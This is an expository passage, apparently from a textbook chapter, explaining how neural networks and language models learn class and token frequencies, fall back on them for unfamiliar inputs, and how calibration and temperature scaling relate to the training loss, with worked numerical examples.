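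Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, reach a milder conclusion by considering a different update, which maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. This update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so two such answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 stay in a two-to-one ratio. The target of such training is the model's own distribution over correct answers.

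Sampling noise still erodes this balance. If the model happens to draw one of two equally good answers more often, training makes that answer more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more of it. Huang and colleagues proved, under a condition on the shape of the entropy, that this lowers the expected entropy even when every answer gets the same reward. A single step can raise the entropy, but it tends to fall over time.

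Reinforcement learning for language models commonly penalizes moving away from the pretrained model, which preserves part of the original frequencies. If p_ref is the pretrained distribution, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best probabilities are proportional to p_ref × exp(r/β). For a constant model that starts at the class frequencies, β = 1 gives 0.799, 0.138 and 0.063, and β = 0.1 gives 0.998 for shirts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds a term that directly matches the model's distribution to one derived from the rewards.

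A reward for correctness also affects how a model handles questions it cannot answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. It suggests telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and adds a reward based on Brier's squared-error score. This proper loss applies to the stated confidence, so the answer probabilities can still concentrate on whichever answers earn the most reward.

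## When class frequencies are learned and when a network falls back on them

A network usually learns the class frequencies roughly long before it learns much about individual inputs, and its outputs often return to those frequencies when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Even in a model that learns only the frequencies, the predicted probabilities of common classes converge far sooner than those of rare ones.

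### Common and rare classes in the constant model

Word frequencies in a text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Yadav and colleagues analyse the constant model on d tokens whose frequencies follow this law exactly. With d = 10,000, the most common token makes up 10.2 per cent of the text and the rarest about one token in 98,000. If all logits start at zero, each token's initial probability is 1/10,000.

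The gradient on each logit is p_k − π_k, which is tiny whenever the probability and the frequency are both tiny, even if one is many times the other. But the gap that must open between two logits depends on the ratio of their tokens' frequencies. The most common token is twice as frequent as the second, so their logits must end up log 2, or 0.69, apart. The tokens ranked 5,000 and 10,000 also differ by a factor of two and need the same gap. With a learning rate of 2, the gap between the top two tokens can open by up to 0.1 per step, so seven steps could be enough. The gap between the two rare tokens opens by at most 0.00002 per step, so it needs at least 34,000 steps.

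A larger learning rate speeds up learning, but a rate much above 20 makes training unstable. The curvature of the loss near its minimum is about 0.1 in the direction of the most common token, so at such a rate the common tokens overshoot further at each step. Even at a rate of 20, the two rare tokens need at least 3,400 steps.

Yadav and colleagues prove that, starting from zero with a learning rate of 2, the loss after T steps exceeds its minimum by at most d/(4T). For d = 10,000 tokens, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 250,000 steps. They also prove that slow convergence is unavoidable, because the number of steps needed to reach any small fixed gap grows almost linearly with d. Their proof follows pairs of tokens like the two above, one twice as frequent as the other.

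Sign descent removes the dependence on the size of the gradient. It moves every logit by the same amount η at each step, up if the gradient is negative and down if it is positive. With a suitable choice of the shared constant, no logit has to travel further than (log d)/2, which is 4.6 for 10,000 tokens. Yadav and colleagues show that the loss gap after T steps is then at most

(log d)² log T / (4T)

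For 10,000 tokens, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 21,000 steps instead of 250,000. The step size must be chosen in advance to suit T, because with a constant step size that is too large, the logits would keep overshooting their targets.

Both bounds are roughly the squared distance to the minimum divided by the number of steps, but they use different distances. The bound for gradient descent uses the ordinary straight-line distance, whose square is the sum of the squared distances along all 10,000 coordinates, so it grows with d. The bound for sign descent uses only the largest distance along any single coordinate, and it grows with log d.

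### What mini-batches do to rare classes

All of this assumes that each step uses the whole dataset. The rarest of the 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary appears in only about 1 per cent of 1,024-token batches. In the other batches, the gradient for its logit is p_k, which is positive, so the logit goes down. When the token does appear, it makes up at least 1/1,024 of the batch, far above its probability, so the logit goes up.

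In ordinary mini-batch training, a rare class's logit gets many small decreases and a few large increases, which average out to the correct update. Sign descent discards the sizes, so if the class appears in one batch out of 100, its logit goes down by η in 99 batches and up by η in the other. The class's predicted probability therefore falls well below its frequency.

In Yadav and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 tokens, sign descent ended with a higher loss than ordinary gradient descent at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024. It did better at 32,768, the largest size they plotted, where each batch contains more tokens than the vocabulary. Their upper bound for mini-batch sign descent with weight decay has a noise term that shrinks with larger batches but not with longer training.

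If the amount of text is fixed, the advantage can reverse. The bound for ordinary gradient descent is lowest with one token per step, where it falls roughly as the square root of d/N, with N the total number of tokens. The best bound for sign descent falls only as the cube root, so with enough text ordinary gradient descent has the better guarantee. These are upper bounds, so either method may do better than its bound.

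Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses in some form, also beat gradient descent on the constant model with exact gradients. Yadav and colleagues could not explain why. Under an existing theory of Adam's speed, its guarantee on this problem is no better than gradient descent's.

### Starting the biases at log π

Counting the labels gives the class frequencies π, so training doesn't have to learn them. Setting each bias to b_k = log π_k before training makes the model's first predictions match these frequencies, provided the other contributions to the logits are close to zero. For the dataset of 70 shirts, 20 coats and 10 bags, the biases are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and training starts with a loss of 0.802 instead of the 1.099 that uniform predictions would give.

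Starting at the class frequencies lowers the initial loss more when the classes are less balanced. When 1 per cent of examples are positive, a two-class model has an initial loss of 0.693 if it starts at one half and 0.056 if it starts at the class frequencies. For 10,000 tokens with Zipf frequencies, the initial loss falls from 9.21 to 6.61. Yadav and colleagues calculate that the excess loss from a uniform start grows roughly as half of log d, minus a smaller correction, where d is the number of tokens.

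The choice of starting biases doesn't move the minimum of the loss, but it matters because the predicted probabilities for rare classes may never get close to the class frequencies in the time available. If slow convergence caused the shortfall in the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT, better starting biases could reduce it.

A class with no examples would get a bias of minus infinity, so it needs a small positive count instead of zero. Randomly initialised weights also contribute to the logits, so the first predictions are close to π only if those contributions are small. Comparing the initial loss with the entropy H(π) shows how close they are.

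### Why frequencies come before details

When a model sees its input, the frequencies usually come first because every example contributes to learning them, while the details of the input pull different examples in different directions. The gradient on the last layer shows this. Suppose all logits start at zero, so that every prediction is 1/K. The slope for the weight w_kj, averaged over the data, is the average of (1/K − y_k)h_j, which splits into two parts:

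average slope = (1/K − π_k) × (average of h_j) − (covariance of y_k and h_j)

The covariance measures whether feature j tends to be higher or lower on examples of class k, so this part contains the information the input gives about the label. The first part depends on class k only through its frequency, and it is large when the features have large averages, as they often do in networks whose hidden units never output negative values. If the biases start at log π, π_k replaces 1/K in the formula and the first part is zero, so only the covariance drives the weights at first.

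A small example shows how much the two speeds can differ. Half the emails in a dataset are kind A and half are kind B. Spam makes up 35 per cent of kind A and 5 per cent of kind B, so 20 per cent of all the emails are spam. A logistic model has a bias and two features. The first feature is 3 for every email, and the second is 1 for kind A and −1 for kind B. The bias and both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2.

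| Steps | Spam probability for A | Spam probability for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Stationary point | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

After ten steps the average prediction is almost exactly right, but the predictions for the two kinds differ by 0.08 instead of 0.30. The bias and the first feature both move the average logit, which makes it 1 + 3² = 10 times as responsive to the average error. Only the second feature can separate the two kinds. The prediction for kind A falls below its target of 0.35 and then rises back, because at first the model treats kind A emails like all the others.

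The argument assumes that the first predictions are nearly uniform, but they often aren't. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, gave CIFAR-10 photos to an untrained ResNet-50, a common image network. The network put nearly all its probability on one class, almost regardless of the photo. Random initial weights can produce such a strong preference, and the favored class is random too.

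Under cross-entropy, this preference disappeared quickly. Within the first pass through the data, the average probability the network gave to the correct class converged to about 0.1 for all ten classes, and accuracy began to rise only later. The preference was another error that all examples correct together, because it was nearly the same for every input. However, each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so this experiment can't show whether the network learned the class frequencies or its outputs merely became uniform.

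Pellegrino and colleagues also tried a loss that ignores any example whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.1 or less, which is meant to protect training from mislabelled data. The untrained network favoured one class and gave the other nine low probabilities, so examples from those nine contributed almost no gradient and the favoured class kept its lead.

### The optimal constant solution

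Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, directly tested whether training passes through the optimal constant solution, their name for the best answer that ignores the input. This solution is π for softmax cross-entropy and the average of the target outputs for squared error.

The theory covers two-layer linear networks trained on squared error with very small steps from small initial weights. Such a network multiplies its input by two weight matrices, so it can represent only linear functions, but the speed at which it learns them can be calculated exactly. The data breaks down into separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs with some strength s. A pattern grows slowly at first, then fast, then levels off. The time it takes to reach half its final size is roughly proportional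 to 1/s.

One of these patterns links the average input to the average output and produces the optimal constant solution. A bias in the first layer acts as an input that every example shares, so it strengthens only this pattern. The bias has this effect even if it starts at zero, because training can change it.

Rubruck and colleagues prove that the constant pattern is the strongest, and is therefore learned first, under a symmetry condition. An example's similarities to all the examples must add up to the same total for every example, and every similarity must be positive. Both requirements apply to the inputs and the outputs, and real datasets meet them only approximately. A bias in the output layer acts even faster, because the small initial weights of the later layer don't slow it down.

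They then trained small convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits. Instead of a one-hot label, each digit had several labels arranged in a hierarchy, some of them shared with other digits. Early in training, the networks gave nearly the same output for every image, close to the average label. Later, the outputs differed between images.

Removing the biases eliminated the constant phase in the linear networks but not in the convolutional networks. Rubruck and colleagues suspected that the images were responsible, since digit images have much in common and a shared part of the input can act like a bias. To test this, they placed the digits of each class in a separate region of a larger image, so that different classes shared no pixels. Networks without biases then skipped the constant phase. In the spam example above, the bias and the constant feature of 3 are both shared inputs,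 and together they account for the fast learning of the average.

### Human learners

Rubruck and colleagues also gave the hierarchical task to ten people, who practised it for about an hour a day over three days. The inputs were eight planets, and participants had to click the three plants that belonged to each one. Some plants belonged to several planets. After each attempt, participants saw the correct answer, and they repeated the trial until they got it right.

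A learner who ignores the planet and goes by frequency clicks widely shared plants even for planets where they don't belong. Rubruck and colleagues therefore measured how often people left wrong plants unclicked at each level of the hierarchy. Early on, this rate dropped for the most widely shared plants, then recovered with practice. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks with biases also showed the drop, while those without biases learned the task without it.

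The comparison is qualitative. The networks produce continuous outputs, which the researchers had to convert into three clicks by random sampling before comparing them with people's clicks. The experiment also can't show why people behave this way, because the effect could come from similarities between the planets rather than from a built-in tendency.

### How far the theory applies to cross-entropy

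The exact solutions hold for squared error, and cross-entropy with softmax has no equivalent. While the logits are small, though, the two losses behave alike. Near zero, softmax is approximately linear:

p_k ≈ 1/K + (z_k − average logit)/K

The gradient p − y is then a linear function of the logits, as it is for squared error, and the same patterns in the data determine which directions move first. The approximation gets worse as the logits grow. With severe class imbalance this happens early, because predicting the class frequencies for every input requires large differences between logits.

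The evidence for cross-entropy is experimental. Rubruck and colleagues trained networks with softmax and cross-entropy on two digits, one shown twice as often as the other. The outputs started near an even split, which is already fairly close to the class frequencies of two thirds and one third, but they moved closer still before the network began to separate the digits. The same happened on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as hair colour, where the networks used a separate two-class cross-entropy for each attribute. Both datasets are a better test than CIFAR-10 because their label frequencies are not uniform.

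A network in this phase predicts common classes too often and rare ones too seldom, regardless of what it later learns. Rubruck and colleagues point out that stopping training in this phase would disadvantage the smaller class.

### From single tokens to pairs in language models

For a language model, the class frequencies are token frequencies. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four models on books and Wikipedia and recorded their predictions at about 200 points during training. Two were transformers, built like GPT-2 and BERT, and two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The GPT-2-style model and one of the LSTMs predicted each token from the text before it, and the other two used the text on both sides.

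At each point, Chang and Bergen used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predictions were from several reference distributions. All four models first moved toward the frequencies of single tokens. They then moved away from these but continued toward the frequencies of token pairs, which give the probability of a token from its immediate neighbours. Finally, they moved away from the pair frequencies too, as they learned to use more of the context. Pair frequencies resemble single-token frequencies, so a model that approaches one also gets closer to the other. This explains the early fall in the distance to the pair frequencies, but not the further fall after the models had moved away from the single-token frequencies.

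A preference for adjacent tokens is unsurprising in LSTMs, but the transformers had no such built-in preference. They began with random representations of each token's position and had to learn which tokens were adjacent. The order in which they learned therefore seems to come from the task and the data.

For rare words, the first stage makes predictions worse. Chang and Bergen give the example of "lollipop", which the models predicted worse than chance after learning token frequencies. An untrained model with a near-uniform output gives "lollipop" a higher probability than its frequency in the text. In a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens with Zipf frequencies, every token ranked below about 1,020 is rarer than one in 10,000. About nine tenths of the vocabulary therefore loses probability at this stage, but these tokens make up less than a quarter of the text, so the average loss still falls.

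Frequency also largely determined when the models learned each word. Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned once its average loss had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Across more than 600 words that children commonly learn early, frequency alone explained over 90 per cent of the variation in when the models learned them, but about 1 per cent of the variation in the age at which children first say them.

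Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) found the same order by a different method in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They used the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and whose developers saved copies throughout training. They generated artificial text that matched only the single-token frequencies of the training data, and more text that matched only its pair frequencies, then measured how well each saved copy predicted each kind of text.

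The loss reached its low point between about 64 and 256 training steps on both texts, earlier on the single-token text than on the pair text. It then rose as the models began to base their predictions on structure that the artificial text lacked. Repeating the training with different random seeds made little difference. Because the text has no structure beyond the frequencies, the models can't predict it well using anything else they have learned.

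In the larger models, the loss on both kinds of text fell again after about 1,000 steps. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the statistics of a passage while processing it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the late fall was greatest toward the end of each sequence, where the model had more preceding text to use. The second fall therefore comes from a different process than the first, in which the model stores frequencies in its weights.

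*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) takes this order as established and looks at the models' internal states. It splits the log-probability of a token given the previous one into two parts:

log p(token | previous token) = log p(token) + correction

The correction, known as pointwise mutual information, measures how much the previous token raises or lowers the next token's probability. In both language models studied, a simple readout of the internal states recovered the first part more accurately than any other quantity tested, and the correction much less accurately. A classifier's logit splits similarly into a bias and a part that depends on the input.

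### Unfamiliar inputs

After training, a network's predictions can return toward the class frequencies when an input is unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions on such inputs tend to move toward the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimizes training loss when the input is ignored. For cross-entropy, this is the class frequencies. The researchers compared ordinary test data with altered or unusual versions, using eight image and text datasets and three loss functions. Networks trained on photos were tested on sketches, paintings and noisy images, and a network trained on Amazon reviews was tested on reviews by other customers.

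To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two apart, and 1 means it always could. They compared this score with the distance between the network's predictions and the constant solution. For cross-entropy, this distance was the divergence from π. The distance tended to shrink as the score rose, across all three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

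A simpler possible explanation for softmax classifiers is that unfamiliar inputs merely shrink the logits toward zero. This would make the predictions uniform, which is the same as π when the classes are equally common. Kang and colleagues recognise this and address it using networks that predict a continuous quantity together with its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted uncertainty rose toward its value in the constant solution, which would not happen if the outputs merely shrank. This supports the general pattern, but softmax classifiers still need to be tested on classes that are not equally common to distinguish a return to π from a drift to uniform predictions.

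The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers. Training makes each layer respond mostly to the few directions its training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal weakens at each layer. Kang and colleagues measured this weakening in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The effect also held with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation, another way of rescaling a network's internal signals.

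Second, the biases mostly determine the output when the signal is weak. When the researchers set the input to one of the last layers to zero, so that only the biases from that layer onward contributed, the output was close to the constant solution.

The training equations don't guarantee this. With a bias, the average prediction matches π, but that match depends on the weights as well as the bias. In the spam example, the constant feature of 3 mostly sets the average, and the bias ends at −0.18. If every feature were zero, the model would predict spam with a probability of 0.46, although only 20 per cent of the emails are spam. Likewise, the earlier logistic model with x and x² as features predicts 0.7 when both are zero, although its class frequency is 0.3.

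Kang and colleagues' theory of the biases has a similar condition. They prove that in a simplified two-class network, the training examples closest to the decision boundary determine the final bias. The bias reflects the class frequencies of the whole dataset only if these examples have the same mix of labels as the dataset. Their measurements suggest that something like this condition holds in the networks they tried, but they don't show when it fails.

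### When predictions do not return to the frequencies

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to fool a network. Adversarial digits were easy to tell from the training data, but the network's predictions for them were further from π than its predictions for ordinary digits, and its internal signals were stronger. This fits the mechanism, since the alteration follows the network's gradients and so tends to push the signal into the directions its layers respond to.

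The second involved a network that estimates people's ages from face photos. Blurring the photos moved its estimates toward the constant solution. Adding impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark specks over a picture, moved them away from it, toward older ages. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An input's distance from the training data therefore matters less than whether it contains something the network responds to.

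*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that these results are compatible with the well-known cases in which networks diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave like a linear function within each region of the input space. Beyond the last region that contains training data, such a network can keep extrapolating linearly, so the gaps between its logits keep widening and its prediction approaches certainty. In high dimensions, and with normalisation layers that keep signals bounded, an unfamiliar input may instead contribute little to the logits, leaving them to depend mostly on the biases. The paper considers this second outcome more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer than an extreme one. Its account of this outcome relies on experiments by Kang and colleagues, and it adds no new test.

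Whether a network can safely fall back on the constant solution depends on what that solution is. Kang and colleagues used a task that gives 1 point for naming the right class, takes away 4 for naming a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a guess that ignores the input earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5 points on average. They trained one network to predict the points for each option, including declining. As its inputs became less familiar, its predictions moved toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so it declined more often.

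An ordinary cross-entropy classifier has no such option, because its constant solution consists only of the class frequencies. It kept naming classes however unfamiliar the inputs became. The two systems scored similarly on familiar data, but the one that predicted points did better on unfamiliar data, and the difference grew as the inputs became less familiar.

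## Calibration of the predicted probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies at every value. For example, if a calibrated spam filter gives 100 emails a spam probability of 0.8, about 80 of them should be spam. Someone who uses these probabilities to decide which emails a person should check needs calibration as well as a correct average. Minimising cross-entropy often produces calibrated models, but it doesn't guarantee calibration.

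### Three strengths of calibration

Calibration comes in weaker and stronger forms. The weakest, calibration on average, requires the mean predicted probability of a class to equal the class's frequency. The word usually means calibration at each predicted probability, which requires that, for every value v, a fraction v of the examples to which the model gives a class probability v belong to that class. Calibration within groups requires the same inside each chosen group, such as emails from unknown senders or emails with attachments. If each distinct input is its own group, the model has to give each input its conditional frequencies q(k|x).

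The three models for the ten photos of shirts and T-shirts differ in which of these conditions they meet:

| Model | On average | At each predicted probability | Within each photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the two photos the wrong way round | yes | no | no |
| Ignores the photo | yes | yes | no |
| Gives each photo its own frequency | yes | yes | yes |

The model that swaps the photos is miscalibrated, because it gives "shirt" a probability of 0.2 on photo A, where 60 per cent of the labels are "shirt". The model that ignores the photo always gives "shirt" a probability of 0.4. It is calibrated, because 40 per cent of all labels are "shirt", so calibration doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes the photos.

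Free bias terms ensure only that the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies on average over the training data. An indicator feature for a group makes the averages match within that group too, but predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 there can still both be wrong.

With many classes, hardly any two inputs receive the same full list of probabilities, so researchers usually check only the most probable class. They call its probability the model's confidence and compare it with the model's accuracy.

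### Logistic regression on two overlapping classes

Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression matches the class frequencies but is still badly calibrated. The two classes are equally common, and each example has one feature x, which is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for negative examples and between −1 and 3 for positive ones. So every example below −1 is negative, every example above 1 is positive, and the two classes are equally common in between.

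By symmetry the bias of the best logistic model is zero, and solving the equation for the weight gives about 1.45. The average prediction is 0.5, as the bias equation requires. Because the prediction rises steadily with x, each predicted probability corresponds to a single value of x, which makes the calibration easy to check:

| Predicted probability | Value of x | True share of positives |
|---|---|---|
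| 0.1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 |

The model's predicted probability matches the true share only at 0.5. Between 0.19 and 0.81, its predictions vary while the true share stays the same, and outside that range the model is underconfident.

The constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here, and logistic regression could produce it by setting the weight to zero. Training moves away from it because its loss is 0.693, while the fitted model's is about 0.424. Minimising a strictly proper loss can thus replace a calibrated model with a miscalibrated one from the same family. Błasiok and colleagues contrast this with the user guide of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which described logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it minimises this loss.

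### When no relabelling lowers the loss

In the example, if we replace every prediction below 0.19 with 0, every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, and every prediction above 0.81 with 1, the loss falls from 0.424 to 0.347, the lowest possible value. This correction depends only on the model's output, not on x.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for two classes and any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs lowers the expected loss. A remapping replaces each output with a probability that depends only on that output.

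If a model is calibrated, the share of positives among the examples with output v is v. A strictly proper loss is lowest on this group when the prediction equals that share, so replacing v with any other value raises the group's loss. Therefore, no function applied to the model's outputs can lower the overall loss.

Suppose the model is not calibrated, so that for some outputs v, the share of positives among the examples with that output is a different number r(v). Replacing each such v with r(v) lowers the loss on those examples and leaves it unchanged on the rest, so a helpful relabelling exists. This argument treats the examples with the same output as a group with its own constant model, as the lookup table did for each input. For cross-entropy, the best relabelling reduces the loss by the average divergence of r(v) from v.

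The condition is much weaker than reaching the lowest possible loss, since a model can meet it while using almost none of the information in its inputs. It also differs from having a zero gradient. The logistic model in the example has the lowest loss of any model in its family, but relabelling its outputs would take it outside that family. A decision tree sorts examples into leaves and gives each leaf a probability, so relabelling its outputs only changes the numbers on the leaves. A tree whose leaf values minimise the loss is therefore calibrated.

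### A version for models that are nearly calibrated

Real networks are neither perfectly calibrated nor able to represent every relabelling, which could jump arbitrarily from one output to the next. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only gradual corrections, and measure calibration with a quantity that suits them. Take a function η that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each prediction p, and that never changes by more than p does. The smooth calibration error is the largest value that the average of

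(y − p) × η(p)

can reach over all such functions. If η is 1 everywhere, this average is the class frequency minus the average prediction, which the bias equation sets to zero. The bias equation is therefore a test with one function out of infinitely many, and a perfectly calibrated model passes them all.

For squared error, let the gap be the most that the loss can fall when we add a gradual correction of this kind to each prediction. The theorem states that

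(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

To prove the first inequality, for any η, let β be the average of (y − p)η(p). Adding βη(p) to every prediction changes the average squared error by −2β² plus β² times the average of η². Since η² is at most 1, the error falls by at least β². If a model has a calibration error of 0.1, a simple correction can therefore reduce its average squared error by at least 0.01.

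For cross-entropy, the corrections apply to the logit and can shift it by at most 4. The largest reduction in cross-entropy from such a correction is at least twice the square of the model's smooth calibration error. So if no such correction lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

A deep network can make a gradual correction with a few extra layers, but logistic regression cannot, because its logit must be a weighted sum of the features. Błasiok and colleagues base several explanations on this difference. The most practical is that developers of a leading model would already have added layers or trained for longer if that easily lowered the loss on new data. This assumes they can find such an improvement when one exists.

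Another explanation has been proved for training that minimises the squared error plus λ times some measure of the network's complexity, assuming that any gradual correction to the predictions adds at most one unit of complexity. At the minimum, no such correction can lower the squared error by more than λ, because it would then lower the total as well. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most the square root of λ. Whether ordinary training behaves like this penalised search is an open conjecture. Błasiok and colleagues also suggest that gradient descent would find simple corrections by itself, but they call this speculative.

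All these results concern the loss on the whole population of examples, so they don't cover a network that has merely memorised its training labels.

### Measurements of image classifiers

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Test examples are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average absolute difference between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of examples in each bin. A network with a confidence of 0.9 on every example and an accuracy of 80 per cent has an error of 0.1.

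*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) traces how these measurements have changed. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident, as expected when logits keep growing on data a network already fits. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that newer networks, including Vision Transformers, were much better calibrated and stayed calibrated more reliably on unusual images. Accuracy and calibration seemed to be improving together.

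Hekler and colleagues tested three recent networks on ImageNet, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found them underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 per cent, but had a calibration error of only 0.038.

The study compares trained networks, so it can't separate the causes. Label smoothing, which is common in ImageNet training, is a likely contributor. A network that minimizes the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 and is right 86.2 per cent of the time has an average confidence about 0.086 too low, close to the error measured for ConvNeXt. If smoothing is the main cause, these networks' outputs are matching the frequencies of the smoothed labels.

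The ranking also depends on the data. On four medical image datasets, which ranged from about 800 to over 110,000 images and included X-rays and ultrasound scans, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature. After training, practitioners freeze the network and choose the T that minimises cross-entropy on held-out data. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities toward uniform, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

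Choosing T adds one more stationarity condition to those that training has already met. With a = 1/T, the loss on one example is

−a z_c + log(exp(a z_1) + … + exp(a z_K))

Its slope with respect to a is (p_1 z_1 + … + p_K z_K) − z_c, where p stands for the probabilities after scaling. At the best temperature, the averages over the held-out set therefore satisfy

average of (p_1 z_1 + … + p_K z_K) = average of z_c

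The left side is the average logit the correct class would have if the model's probabilities were right, and the right side is its actual average logit. The curvature of the loss with respect to a is the variance of the logits under p, so there is only one minimum.

After 100 steps, the model with one weight gave the training label a probability of 0.99, although the true probability was 0.9. Its logit was 4.59 for the agreeing label and 0 for the other. If its probabilities were right, the correct label's logit would average 0.99 × 4.59 = 4.54, but on new data it averages 0.9 × 4.59 = 4.13. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.09 brings the probability to 0.9 and lowers the loss on new data from 0.469 to 0.325. After a million steps, the same correction takes a temperature of about 6.3.

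Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, so it can't repair every kind of miscalibration. For the two overlapping classes, the best temperature is exactly 1 because training had already chosen the best weight. That model passes both the bias test and the temperature test, but its predicted probabilities are still wrong at almost every value. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from old probabilities to new ones, would correct them, because the true class frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises.

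Measurements by Hekler and colleagues are consistent with this. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Isotonic regression and a spline-based method did better than temperature scaling on every architecture.

Temperature scaling's correction holds only for data like the held-out set. Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 19 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence. This worsened the calibration of older networks, which were already overconfident or nearly so, but it offset the underconfidence of newer ones and reduced their calibration error. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence on clean images, so the scaled networks lost this benefit. At the highest severity, EVA's calibration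 error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

Both the measurement and the correction also treat the recorded label as the truth. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the usual methods assume one-hot labels, and proposes calibrating to the distribution of annotators' answers instead. Suppose six in ten annotators call each of several blurry photos a shirt, and the dataset records the majority's choice. A model that gives "shirt" a probability of 0.6 on these photos looks underconfident, because their recorded label is always "shirt".

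### Why a calibrated language model makes errors

A base model, which is a language model that has only been through pretraining, assigns every possible text a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities, so minimising the average token loss is the same as minimising the cross-entropy on whole texts. Kalai and colleagues apply the stationarity argument to whole texts to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce.

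Let p be the probabilities of texts in the training distribution and p̂ the model's. Choose a threshold, and let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. Multiply the model's probabilities for all these texts by a factor s, and divide everything by the new total. The loss becomes

old loss − p(T) log s + log(s p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T))

If the probability of every text in T is multiplied by s and the distribution is renormalized, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), the predicted mass of T minus its true mass. This scaling is equivalent to adding a single bias, log s, to the logit of every text in T. If the model gives these texts a total probability of 0.7 but they make up only 0.6 of the training distribution, shrinking their probabilities slightly would lower the loss. A trained model that can represent such a change should therefore have almost no gap.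 Kalai and colleagues write δ for the size of the gap and describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. Even a model that gives every text the same probability has δ = 0.

A lower bound on errors follows. Divide the plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now set a test in which half the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. To take the test, the model calls a text valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

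error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately:

- Above the threshold, the mistakes on the test are errors that the model calls valid. Each adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, and the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much.
- Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model calls errors. Their true mass is twice what they add to the misclassification rate. By the definition of δ, the model gives the region below the threshold at least that mass minus δ. The valid texts there can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

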